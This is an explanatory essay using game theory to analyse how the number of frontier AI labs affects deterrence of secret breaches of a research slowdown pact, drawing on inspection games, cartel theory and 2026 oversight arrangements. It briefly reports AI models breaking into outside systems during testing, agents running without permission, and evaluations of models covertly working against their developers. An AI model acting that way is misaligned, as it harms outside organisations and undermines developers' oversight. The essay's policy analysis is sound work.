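# How the number of rival AI labs changes the deterrent value of detection

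## What detection deters, and where the number of labs enters

Deterrence by detection means discouraging a forbidden act by making people expect to be caught and punished. Tax audits, arms inspections and cartel enforcement all rely on it. The problem of deterring secret violations now arises in artificial intelligence (AI) too, because the companies that build the most capable models have begun to discuss slowing down together, and each has reason to fear that a rival would secretly break the agreement. In 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down at once, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing the race.

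A frontier lab is a developer that can train AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best of the day. When such labs make an agreement, how well the threat of detection deters violations depends partly on the number of labs. More labs could strengthen or weaken deterrence, since each one adds a well-informed observer of the others but also gives inspectors more to cover.

### Six labs and one secret project

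Suppose six labs agree not to let a newly trained model run research on its own successor without people directing the work. The labs bound by the agreement are its parties, and n is the number of parties, so here n = 6. One party, Lab A, considers running the research anyway, in a data centre where it expects nobody to look. That would be a defection, which means secretly doing what the agreement forbids or omitting what it requires.

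The case is invented, though not far-fetched. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading lab that already applies a small version of this to itself. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

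Lab A compares what it would gain with what it would risk. The threat of detection deters it when

$$p \cdot L > G$$

where p is the chance that somebody detects a continuing defection in one period (a quarter, say), L is what Lab A loses if caught, and G is what a quarter of cheating brings in. The left-hand side is the deterrent value of detection. If the secret research is worth 4 units a quarter and getting caught costs 16, p has to exceed one in four.

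The condition makes two important simplifications by treating Lab A as risk-neutral and using a single p. Deterrence depends on what Lab A believes p to be, so even excellent inspectors do not deter it if it does not know about them.

The number of labs can change both terms on the left:

$$p(n) \cdot L(n) > G$$

The number of labs, n, affects the probability of detection, p, in two opposing ways. More labs can mean less scrutiny of each one. Auditors who can properly examine three labs every three months would cover half of a group of six, but only a quarter of a group of twelve. However, more labs also means more observers. In a group of six, a lab has five rivals that might notice something odd in its hiring, chip orders or pace of releases, compared with eleven in a group of twelve.

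One part of L is the penalty, and n affects both its severity and its credibility. Whoever imposes the penalty usually suffers some harm too. When there are only two labs, the injured one knows that nobody else will act, whereas each of eleven can leave the job to the others. But if the eleven acted together, they could cut Lab A off from much more than a single lab could. The other part of L is how the remaining labs react. Lab A loses the benefit of their restraint if they abandon the agreement, but keeps it if they complain and still comply, in which case getting caught hurts Lab A less than it feared.

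These effects pull in different directions, so the sign of the total depends on their sizes. Say that growth from six parties to twelve lowers p from 0.30 to 0.20. With G at 4, the loss needed to deter Lab A rises from about 13 to 20. If the extra observers outweigh the thinner audits and p climbs to 0.40 instead, a loss of just over 10 will do. (G may move with n as well, since a secret lead over eleven rivals need not be worth the same as a lead over five. Holding it fixed isolates what detection contributes.)

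### Where the loss comes from when nobody can levy a fine

If no court or regulator enforces the agreement, much of L has to come from how the other labs behave afterwards. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can base each move on what happened earlier. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a player who cheats now may face uncooperative partners later.

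Lab A earns c in a quarter when every lab complies, d when it alone cheats, and u when the agreement has collapsed and every lab races, where d > c > u. The other labs follow a grim trigger, meaning that they comply until they detect a defection, then drop the agreement for good. Lab A's discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's.

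Cheating for a quarter brings Lab A an extra d − c straight away. With probability p the others find out, and from the next quarter on Lab A earns u where it would have earned c. That shortfall, c − u in every future quarter, is worth δ(c − u)/(1 − δ) today. Lab A therefore complies when

$$p \cdot \frac{\delta (c-u)}{1-\delta} > d - c$$

This is the earlier condition with L and G written out in full. The algebra gives the same threshold for a lab that plans to cheat every quarter until somebody stops it.

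With c = 10, d = 14 and u = 6, the gain from cheating is 4 a quarter, and the detection chance needed to deter it depends heavily on patience:

| Discount factor (δ) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection chance needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | above 11% |
| 0.8 | 16 | above 25% |
| 0.7 | 9.3 | above 43% |
| 0.5 | 4 | certain detection only breaks even |

Interest rates alone would never push a quarterly δ down to 0.7, but δ also depends on the chance that there will be no next round, because the agreement lapses, the company fails, or one lab pulls so far ahead that its rivals can no longer hurt it. The last possibility deserves the most attention when AI research is automated. If Lab A believes that a year of secret work would put it permanently out of its rivals' reach, it will hardly weigh losses that arrive after that year, and even quite good detection will do little to deter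 it.

In theory, a known end date also undermines an agreement. In the final quarter, labs have no future cooperation to lose, so they all cheat. Because they can foresee this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the quarter before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. An agreement with a fixed expiry and no prospect of renewal therefore needs external penalties.

Lab A is also more likely to be caught the longer it cheats. A 15% chance of detection per quarter compounds to about 48% over a year. But even if Lab A is caught, it may get to keep what it has already learned.

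### Noticing a breach, naming the lab, and everyone knowing

The term p covers several events that don't always occur together. Somebody may notice that a breach has happened, for instance because electricity use suggests a large undeclared computing job. Somebody may then attribute the breach to a particular lab. And the evidence may become common knowledge, meaning that every lab knows it, every lab knows that the others know it, and so on.

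Detection can fail because no one notices, even when the targets have every reason to want to know. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and PYMNTS reported that some of the affected organizations never noticed. The break-ins were accidents, and no lab was cheating on a pact.

A defection counts as detected only when at least one other actor has evidence that ties it to a particular lab. A general suspicion that someone is cheating gives Lab A little to fear individually. It may frighten honest labs into leaving, but that hurts all parties alike, whether or not Lab A cheated.

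Common knowledge matters when a penalty requires several labs to act together. Lab B might have solid proof against Lab A and still hold back because it doubts that Labs C and D have seen the same proof or would act on it. A public report from an auditor they all trust removes most of that doubt, while private tip-offs to each lab leave it in place.

Suppose, for illustration, that in any quarter there is a 50% chance that someone notices a breach, a 60% chance of then tying it to Lab A, and a 50% chance that the proof then becomes public in a form everyone accepts. The chance of detection is 30%, and the chance of common knowledge is 15%. Using the loss of 16 from the table, a penalty that one informed rival can trigger has a deterrent value of 4.8, enough to outweigh a gain of 4. A penalty of the same size that requires common knowledge has a deterrent value of 2.4, so Lab A cheats.

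### Three different counts of labs

"The number of labs" can mean the parties to an agreement, the labs able to work at the frontier, or the labs close enough to catch up if the leaders slow down. People often use one figure for all three, but lists from the autumn of 2026 show that the counts can differ widely.

A pact can easily have many parties and still leave out half of the labs whose cheating would matter most. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the heads of the "four biggest AI labs" had endorsed a slower pace, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) names them as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Six companies signed the White House accord later that month, among them Nvidia, which is chiefly a chipmaker. In November ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The full list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği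 için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) includes Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Synthesia, a maker of AI video. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all three groups.

The labs close enough to catch up are harder to count, because the number depends on how long the leaders hold back. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that American frontier labs are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Suppose the leaders slow to half speed while a follower continues at their original speed. A follower that starts four months behind would catch up in eight months, and one that starts nine months behind would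 take eighteen. These times are probably too short for followers that learn a lot from the leaders' releases, since their own progress would slow as well.

Each count affects the deterrence condition differently. The number of parties determines how much work inspectors have, and the list of parties determines who must comply. The frontier count gives a rough idea of who could defect with serious effect and who has the expertise to recognize the signs. Labs within reach of the frontier reduce the value of belonging to the agreement if they stay outside it. In the earlier example, with δ at 0.8, suppose an unbound follower's progress cuts what Lab A earns under full compliance from 10 to 8. If the gain from cheating stays at 4, the loss from a collapse of the agreement halves from 16 to 8, and the detection chance needed to deter Lab A doubles to 50%, even though the inspectors and the six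 parties are the same.

### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a common undertaking among the American labs is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the commitments as voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine sets out its four layers of control:

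- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

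The Accord resembles the invented case only in the number six. It covers how companies control their models, and it doesn't limit what research they may run or how fast. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. PYMNTS pointed out that it also carries no penalties and no duty to publish audit results. The Accord itself therefore adds nothing to L, so any deterrence has to come from elsewhere, such as customers, the press or the White House. It does raise p, since an external auditor may well find a problem, but the auditor reports to the lab's own board, and rivals may never hear about the problem.

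In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for steering the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They do not ask for a pause, and they say that tools for coordinating across the frontier don't exist yet. They signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't bind any lab. The signatories also agree on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

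A joint standards body is further from existence. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modeled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, whose account 李 relays in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They expected a launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. These listed functions do not include fines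 or expulsions. Membership was undecided, and the organizers did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or the many developers of open models.

Governments are among the signatories of the Paris Call. Its text, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the matters that need immediate results. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it toothless.

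No publicly known agreement among AI labs to limit or slow their research is both binding and verified. Some labs have acted alone, by delaying a training run or admitting embedded evaluators (outside staff with almost as much access as employees), and some have said they would slow down if others did. An Axios column from early December, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace. The column also quotes him arguing that only a legal mandate can make everyone comply.

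Antitrust law may also prevent the labs from creating the missing penalties by contract. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support, and he has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. Fladgate reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the companies he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. His concern is that coordination would entrench the few companies already at the frontier.

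## One inspection capacity spread over more labs

If inspectors can examine k labs at a time and pick them at random, each of the n parties has a k/n chance of a visit. Inspectors may also visit and find nothing, so let s be the chance that a visit uncovers a continuing defection. Leaving reports from rivals aside, the chance that inspectors catch Lab A in a given quarter is

$$p = s \cdot \frac{k}{n}$$

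Putting this into the deterrence condition gives the largest group that the inspectors can keep honest:

$$n < \frac{s \, k \, L}{G}$$

With three teams, visits that succeed 80% of the time, a loss of 16 and a gain of 4, inspections can deter at most nine labs. A tenth would lower p to 24%, below the 25% that deterrence requires. Since every lab faces the same odds, all ten would then have reason to cheat, including the nine that complied before.

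The random choice of lab matters because under a fixed rota with the same average number of visits, Lab A can schedule its secret work for the quarters between its inspections, provided it can remove the evidence before the next one.

Inspectors could instead put a small team in every lab. Suppose a full team uncovers 80% of violations, half a team 55% and a quarter of a team 33%, because the most obvious evidence turns up early. Three full teams visiting six labs at random would catch a violator 40% of the time, while half a team in each lab would catch it 55% of the time. With twelve labs, the figures drop to 20% and 33%. Light coverage everywhere does better in this example, but only because a small team still finds much of what a full team would. If inspectors need weeks to learn their way around a lab's code and computing clusters, a quarter of a team may find nothing.

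### Inspection as a game

Game theorists call this sort of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control work in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

In the simplest version, one inspector faces one lab. The lab complies if the inspector always visits, which makes the visits a waste of money, but it cheats if the inspector never visits. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The inspector visits with probability G/(sL), which leaves the lab indifferent between cheating and complying, and the lab cheats just often enough to make the visits worth their cost. A larger penalty lets the inspector visit less often but doesn't make the lab cheat less often.

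The result improves if the inspector can publicly commit to a visiting rate and keep to it even when it expects to find nothing. A rate slightly above G/(sL) then deters the lab completely. An inspectorate with a fixed mandate and a protected budget can keep such a commitment more easily than one that has to justify each visit by what it found on the last.

With several labs, the inspector also has to divide a limited staff among them. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) treats a case like this, in which one inspector distributes staff over facilities in several countries and each country acts in its own interest. For an inspector who can commit, the requirement for deterring every lab is

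$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{G_i}{s \, L_i} < k$$

where G and L can now differ from lab to lab. Take two leading labs that would each gain 8 from cheating and four followers that would each gain 2. All six would lose 16 if caught, and visits never fail. Each leader needs a visiting rate just above one half, and each follower just above one eighth, which adds up to about one and a half teams. Two teams are therefore enough if they favour the leaders. If they choose at random, each lab faces a one-in-three chance and an expected loss of 5.3, so the followers comply and both leaders cheat. A new party thus adds to the inspectors' burden in proportion to its temptation, and four more followers would take up no more capacity than one more leader.

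When there aren't enough inspectors to deter every lab, treating all labs equally can be the worst choice. Suppose the six identical labs from earlier, each with a gain of 4 from cheating, face only one inspection team. If the team picks at random from all six, each lab has an expected loss of 2.7, so all six cheat. If it picks from only three, those three have an expected loss of 5.3 and comply, while the other three cheat because they won't be inspected.

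Real inspectors also have to interpret ambiguous evidence. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore build on statistical hypothesis testing, where lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more violations but accuses more innocent people. Unlike in ordinary statistics, one has to assume, as Avenhaus puts it, that the violator acts strategically. Lab A would choose the form of cheating that looks most like permitted work.

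### How one violation shelters the next

Each lab's risk can depend on how many labs cheat, as well as on how many labs there are. Proving a case and imposing a penalty take time, expert staff and political attention, and when several labs cheat at once there may not be enough of these for every case. Criminologists call this enforcement swamping.

Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, start from the premise that punishment is scarce and costly. They show that making punishment more likely for offenders can reduce how much punishment the authorities hand out, because it can tip a group from many people offending to few.

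Suppose the enforcers know which labs have cheated but can investigate and penalize only one per quarter, which they choose at random from the cheaters. A lab gains 4 by cheating and loses 16 if it is penalized.

| Labs cheating, including Lab A | Chance that Lab A is the one penalized | Lab A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16 |
| 2 | 50% | 8 |
| 3 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2 |
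| 6 | 17% | 2.7 |

Lab A should comply if everyone else does, but cheat if four others are cheating. A group of six can therefore end up with every lab complying or every lab cheating, even with the same labs, penalty and enforcers. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, gives the example of a school class that, with the same children and teacher, may turn out well-behaved or unruly because of random accidents at the start of the period.

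Universal cheating can sustain itself only if there are enough labs. With three labs, each would still expect to lose 5.3 if all of them cheated, so universal cheating could not last, but with five or more it can. In general, when the enforcers can impose S penalties per quarter, universal cheating sustains itself once the number of labs, n, exceeds S · L/G. Adding labs beyond that point need not disturb an agreement that everyone already keeps, but it makes a run of bad luck or bad faith much harder to reverse.

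A brief increase in capacity can reverse widespread cheating. If enforcers facing six cheating labs can impose a second penalty, each lab's expected loss rises to 5.3 and all six have reason to stop. Once they have stopped, a single available penalty is enough to deter them, and the enforcers seldom have to use it. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect, as Kleiman argues. The mechanism doesn't depend on the details of this example. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) find that multiple equilibria arise naturally when the authorities choose their resources in advance and cannot easily add to them later.

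### Announcing who comes first

Kleiman and Kilmer's remedy is to concentrate penalties on a few offenders instead of spreading the risk evenly. Computational Legal Studies quotes their conclusion that concentration lowers the amount of punishment needed to tip the system toward compliance, especially when warnings come first. Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report for the US Justice Department, likewise favours targeted zero tolerance over an "equal-opportunity" approach.

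An example with two labs and one penalty shows why this works. The penalty is again 16, but the gain from cheating is now 10. For the case where both labs cheat, the enforcers can either plan to draw lots or announce beforehand that they will penalize Lab A.

| Who cheats | Loss when the enforcers draw lots | Loss when Lab A is first in line |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A only | A loses 16 | A loses 16 |
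| Lab B only | B loses 16 | B loses 16 |
| Both | Each expects to lose 8 | A loses 16, B loses nothing |

Under the lottery, each lab will cheat if it expects the other to, since the expected penalty of 8 is less than the gain of 10. With the announced order, Lab A faces a penalty of 16 if it cheats, whatever Lab B does, so it complies. Lab B can work out that it would then be the only cheat and would face the penalty itself, so it complies too, and the enforcers never have to impose the penalty.

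The same reasoning works for a list of any length, so in theory a single credible penalty could deter six or sixty labs. But the reasoning depends on assumptions that a pact between AI labs might not meet.

The most important condition for an order of priority to work is that enforcers can tell who has cheated. Priority rations punishment, but it does much less for a shortage of inspectors, who have to decide where to go before they know who has cheated. If a single inspection team announces that it will spend every quarter at Lab A, Lab A complies and Lab B cheats undetected. Priority becomes useful after a less intensive method has shown which labs deserve a full investigation.

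The labs must also know the order and believe it. A systematic review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, lists a direct and explicit message to the people concerned as a key element of such strategies in policing. Lab B must also believe that Lab A has understood the threat and will respond sensibly, which gets harder with more labs. Suppose each lab has an independent 95% chance of complying as it should. The last lab in a line of six will find the penalty still unused 77% of the time, which gives it an expected loss of 12.4 and a good reason to comply. The last lab in a line of twelve will find it unused only 57% of the time, so its expected loss is just 9.1 and it cheats.

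The penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating for every lab near the front of the line. Suppose Lab B would gain 20 from cheating, which is more than the penalty. If Lab B is first in line, it cheats and uses up the penalty, leaving Lab A free to cheat too. If Lab B is last, Lab A still complies. The enforcers should therefore start with the labs they can deter, even if another lab is more tempted to cheat.

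Finally, this works only if the labs don't strike a deal. By cheating together they gain 20 and incur one penalty of 16, so Lab B could compensate Lab A with research that Lab A values at 7, and both would be better off. One lab also has to take first place. A public draw at the start of each quarter might make that easier to accept, as long as every lab knows the result before deciding whether to comply.

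### Who could do the inspecting

The closest thing AI labs have to inspectors is the small group of embedded evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei gave them the job of checking that a lab keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. By November, he wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators.

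Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

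Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match this with "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gives its assessors less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

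| Lab | Evaluator | Subject | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | One chapter of a risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour | One large training run, with a broader second assessment under discussion |
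| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of these people study how models behave, not whether the company is running forbidden research. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Only METR's team at Anthropic has a remit close to checking compliance with a pact. If the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to limit their research tomorrow, only one lab would have a resident team with roughly the right job, so k would be about one.

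Even that team might be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and contrasts them with the rotating teams of examiners inside large banks. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in saying that labs need more of them, but it is hard to dispute that six people are few for a whole company's output. Earlier exercises were even smaller. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later one METR and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's.

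Government institutes add some expertise. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI staff found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and used them in an attack that worked about half the time. Such product testing is demanding, but a lab could cooperate fully with it while running a secret project elsewhere.

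Adding labs also has a different effect when evaluators are resident. The k/n formula describes inspectors who might turn up at any lab, whereas METR's six people stay at Anthropic. A seventh lab would not change their chance of catching Anthropic, but it would be one more lab with no evaluators inside. Because labs choose whether to admit evaluators, those without them may well include the ones with the most to hide.

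### Can inspection keep up with more labs?

Adding labs dilutes inspection only if capacity stays fixed, and capacity can grow too. Giving six labs a team of six each would take 36 people, and twelve labs would need 72. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money need not be the obstacle. Suitable people are harder to find than money. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, and many of them work for the labs that need inspecting.

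In nuclear inspection, capacity grows with the number of sites under some arrangements but not others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, Scher notes, so a new plant gets its own inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a few hundred inspectors for well over a thousand facilities and other sites. It cannot keep an inspector at each one, so it relies heavily on visits, seals and cameras. Its member states set its budget, and for long stretches they have held it almost flat in real terms while the amount of material to check grew. An inspectorate that depended on voluntary contributions from AI labs would resemble the IAEA more than the American regulator, because the labs it inspected would also determine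 its budget. The labs could avoid this by making each new party pay for a full inspection team as a condition of joining.

The timing of enforcement also matters. In *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) find that when other policies raise the rewards of illegal trade, enforcement has more effect if it comes before the market has grown. Similarly, in the six-lab example, one available penalty is enough to preserve compliance, but restoring it takes two. Inspectors hired a year after the new labs join could therefore face a much harder task than those hired beforehand.

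Inspectors can also save effort by reusing methods. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk of AI agents running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a one-month window. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that the exercise could be repeated periodically, and adds that METR has released its platform for running large evaluations so that others can use it. If designing an assessment takes 30 person-weeks and applying it takes 10 per lab, assessing six labs takes 90 person-weeks and assessing twelve takes 150, so doubling the number of labs increases the work by two-thirds.

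The savings are likely to be largest for tests of models and smallest for searches of companies, because each lab has its own code, clusters and hiding places. Software might narrow that gap. Scher suggests having AI systems screen all the code at high-risk labs for forbidden research, which could cover many labs at once, and report only relevant findings, which would protect trade secrets. The difficulties he names include making sure that the review happens every time and that nobody can trick or corrupt the reviewing AI.

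Comparison is the one respect in which additional labs could make inspection itself easier. Among Scher's 28 candidate mechanisms is testing models for capability gains that a lab's declared work cannot explain. A sudden gain at one lab means little in isolation, because the whole field might have moved. Other labs supply a baseline. If honest labs' yearly progress on some test varies around a common trend with standard deviation σ, the gap between one lab and the average of the others has a standard deviation of

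$$\sigma \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n-1}}$$

If σ is 10 points, the gap varies by about 14 points with two labs, 11 with six and 10.4 with twelve. Most of the improvement comes by the sixth lab, and adding more labs cannot reduce the noise below 10 points.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of labs grows. If inspectors flag any lab more than two standard deviations above the trend, an honest lab has about a 2.3% chance of being flagged by luck. The chance of flagging at least one honest lab is roughly 13% in a group of six and 24% in a group of twelve. Each false alarm takes investigators away from other work. Being able to compare labs is therefore a good reason to have six under inspection instead of two, but a poor reason to have twelve instead of six.

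It also requires somebody to see results from all the labs, and current arrangements limit that. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. These precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder to notice that one lab is progressing faster than its declared methods should allow. A joint body could receive a few standardized test scores from each resident team without receiving trade secrets.

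Such scores would provide the low-effort first stage that an announced order of priority needs. The inspectors could test every lab's models each quarter and publish a rule that the lab with the largest unexplained gain will be fully investigated first. Several labs cheating together could no longer rely on random selection to protect most of them, and each would have reason to keep its gains smaller than the others'. However, the rule only covers models that the labs submit, and a lab that trained its best model in secret would be unlikely to submit it.

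## Rival labs as observers: what they see and whether they report it

Rival labs, as well as inspectors, might catch Lab A, because they hire from the same small pool of researchers, buy chips from the same suppliers and know what frontier research looks like. Economists have studied this kind of mutual surveillance mainly in cartels, where companies agree to keep prices high and each can profit by secretly undercutting the rest. Members of an illegal cartel can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they have to catch cheaters themselves.

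### How cartel members catch a secret discount

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated the policing of a cartel as a problem of information. Suppose a seller offers a secret discount to r customers, and each offer has a chance h of coming to a rival's attention. The chance that rivals hear of at least one offer is

$$1-(1-h)^{r}$$

Even if rivals have only a 1% chance of hearing about a discount from any one customer, they have a 63% chance of hearing about one offered to 100 customers and will almost certainly hear about one offered to 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price for small buyers but secretly undercut each other for large ones.

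Rivals who never hear of the discount can still infer it from sales, because a discount is worth offering only if it wins customers the cheat would not otherwise have had. But customers also switch for innocent reasons. Carlton and Peltzman, in their *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), compare the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, since that is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is almost seven standard deviations out, so the player should suspect the die. AI labs have far fewer observations to go on, because each lab releases only a handful of major models a year.

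More rivals don't necessarily make a cheat easier to catch. In one of Stigler's calculations, ten sellers share 100 buyers, and each buyer has a 90% chance of returning to the same seller. A cheat can take enough customers from any one rival to raise its own sales by 5.4% before that rival has reason to suspect it. The figure is about the same with five sellers (5.6%) or twenty (5.5%). But a cheat with nine rivals can take that many customers from each of them, for a total gain of about 50%, because each rival's loss is small enough to attribute to chance. Lab A could similarly hire one researcher from each of eleven rivals instead of eleven from the same one.

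Stigler also compared advertising rates at 345 radio stations in four American states and found that rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations. This is weak evidence about detection, since prices depend on much else, but it fits his view that the number of rivals is only one of several influences, along with the number of buyers and the relative sizes of the firms.

### Many observers, one source

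Stigler's formula counts customers, but the same reasoning applies to rivals. Let q be the chance that a given rival obtains evidence of Lab A's defection in one quarter. If the n − 1 rivals notice things independently, the chance that at least one of them has evidence is

$$1-(1-q)^{n-1}$$

With q at 10%, this comes to 41% in a group of six and 69% in a group of twelve. Each new observer adds less than the one before, because it matters only when all the others have missed the breach. The first adds 10 percentage points and the eleventh about 3.5.

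The gain from having more rivals disappears if they all judge Lab A by one public leaderboard and would draw the same conclusion from it. Eleven rivals are then no more likely to notice a breach than one. A shared source can also reduce the gain without eliminating it. Suppose a supplier they all use reveals something in 20% of quarters, and each rival then has an even chance of spotting it. Each rival still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of them spots it can't exceed 20%, however many rivals there are.

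| Parties | Rivals observing Lab A | Independent sources | One leaky supplier | Identical information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 6 | 5 | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| 12 | 11 | 69% | 20% | 10% |

Increasing the number of parties from six to twelve therefore raises the chance of detection by 28 percentage points when the sources are independent, and by less than one point when they all depend on the leaky supplier. A new party improves detection most if it has its own way of learning about Lab A, perhaps because it rents space in the same data centre or employs many of Lab A's former researchers.

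### What a rival can and cannot see

Rivals can test any model that Lab A releases and track how often it releases one. They can also watch its job advertisements, notice when their own staff leave to join it, and hear from suppliers that it has been buying heavily. All of these signs have innocent explanations.

| What rivals observe | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A released model is much better than Lab A's declared work would suggest | Undeclared training or research | A good idea |
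| Releases come faster than before | AI systems are doing forbidden research | Lab A is releasing finished work sooner |
| Lab A recruits a team of specialists | A secret project | Ordinary expansion |
| Lab A orders more chips or electricity | An undeclared computing cluster | More paying customers |

Rivals can't directly see what Lab A trains or how it uses its unreleased models, which can be among a lab's most capable. In its report on the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". Competitors could not test that model, and it is the kind a lab would use for secret research on successor models.

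A cartel member that secretly cuts its price gains nothing until customers respond, and their response exposes the cheating. Secret AI research, by contrast, can make Lab A stronger for months before any customer sees a product. If Lab A keeps its best model in-house, rivals may learn of the breach only after it has gained a lead they cannot close. Lab A gives up revenue from the model by doing this, so the method suits a rich lab better than one that needs sales to fund its next training run.

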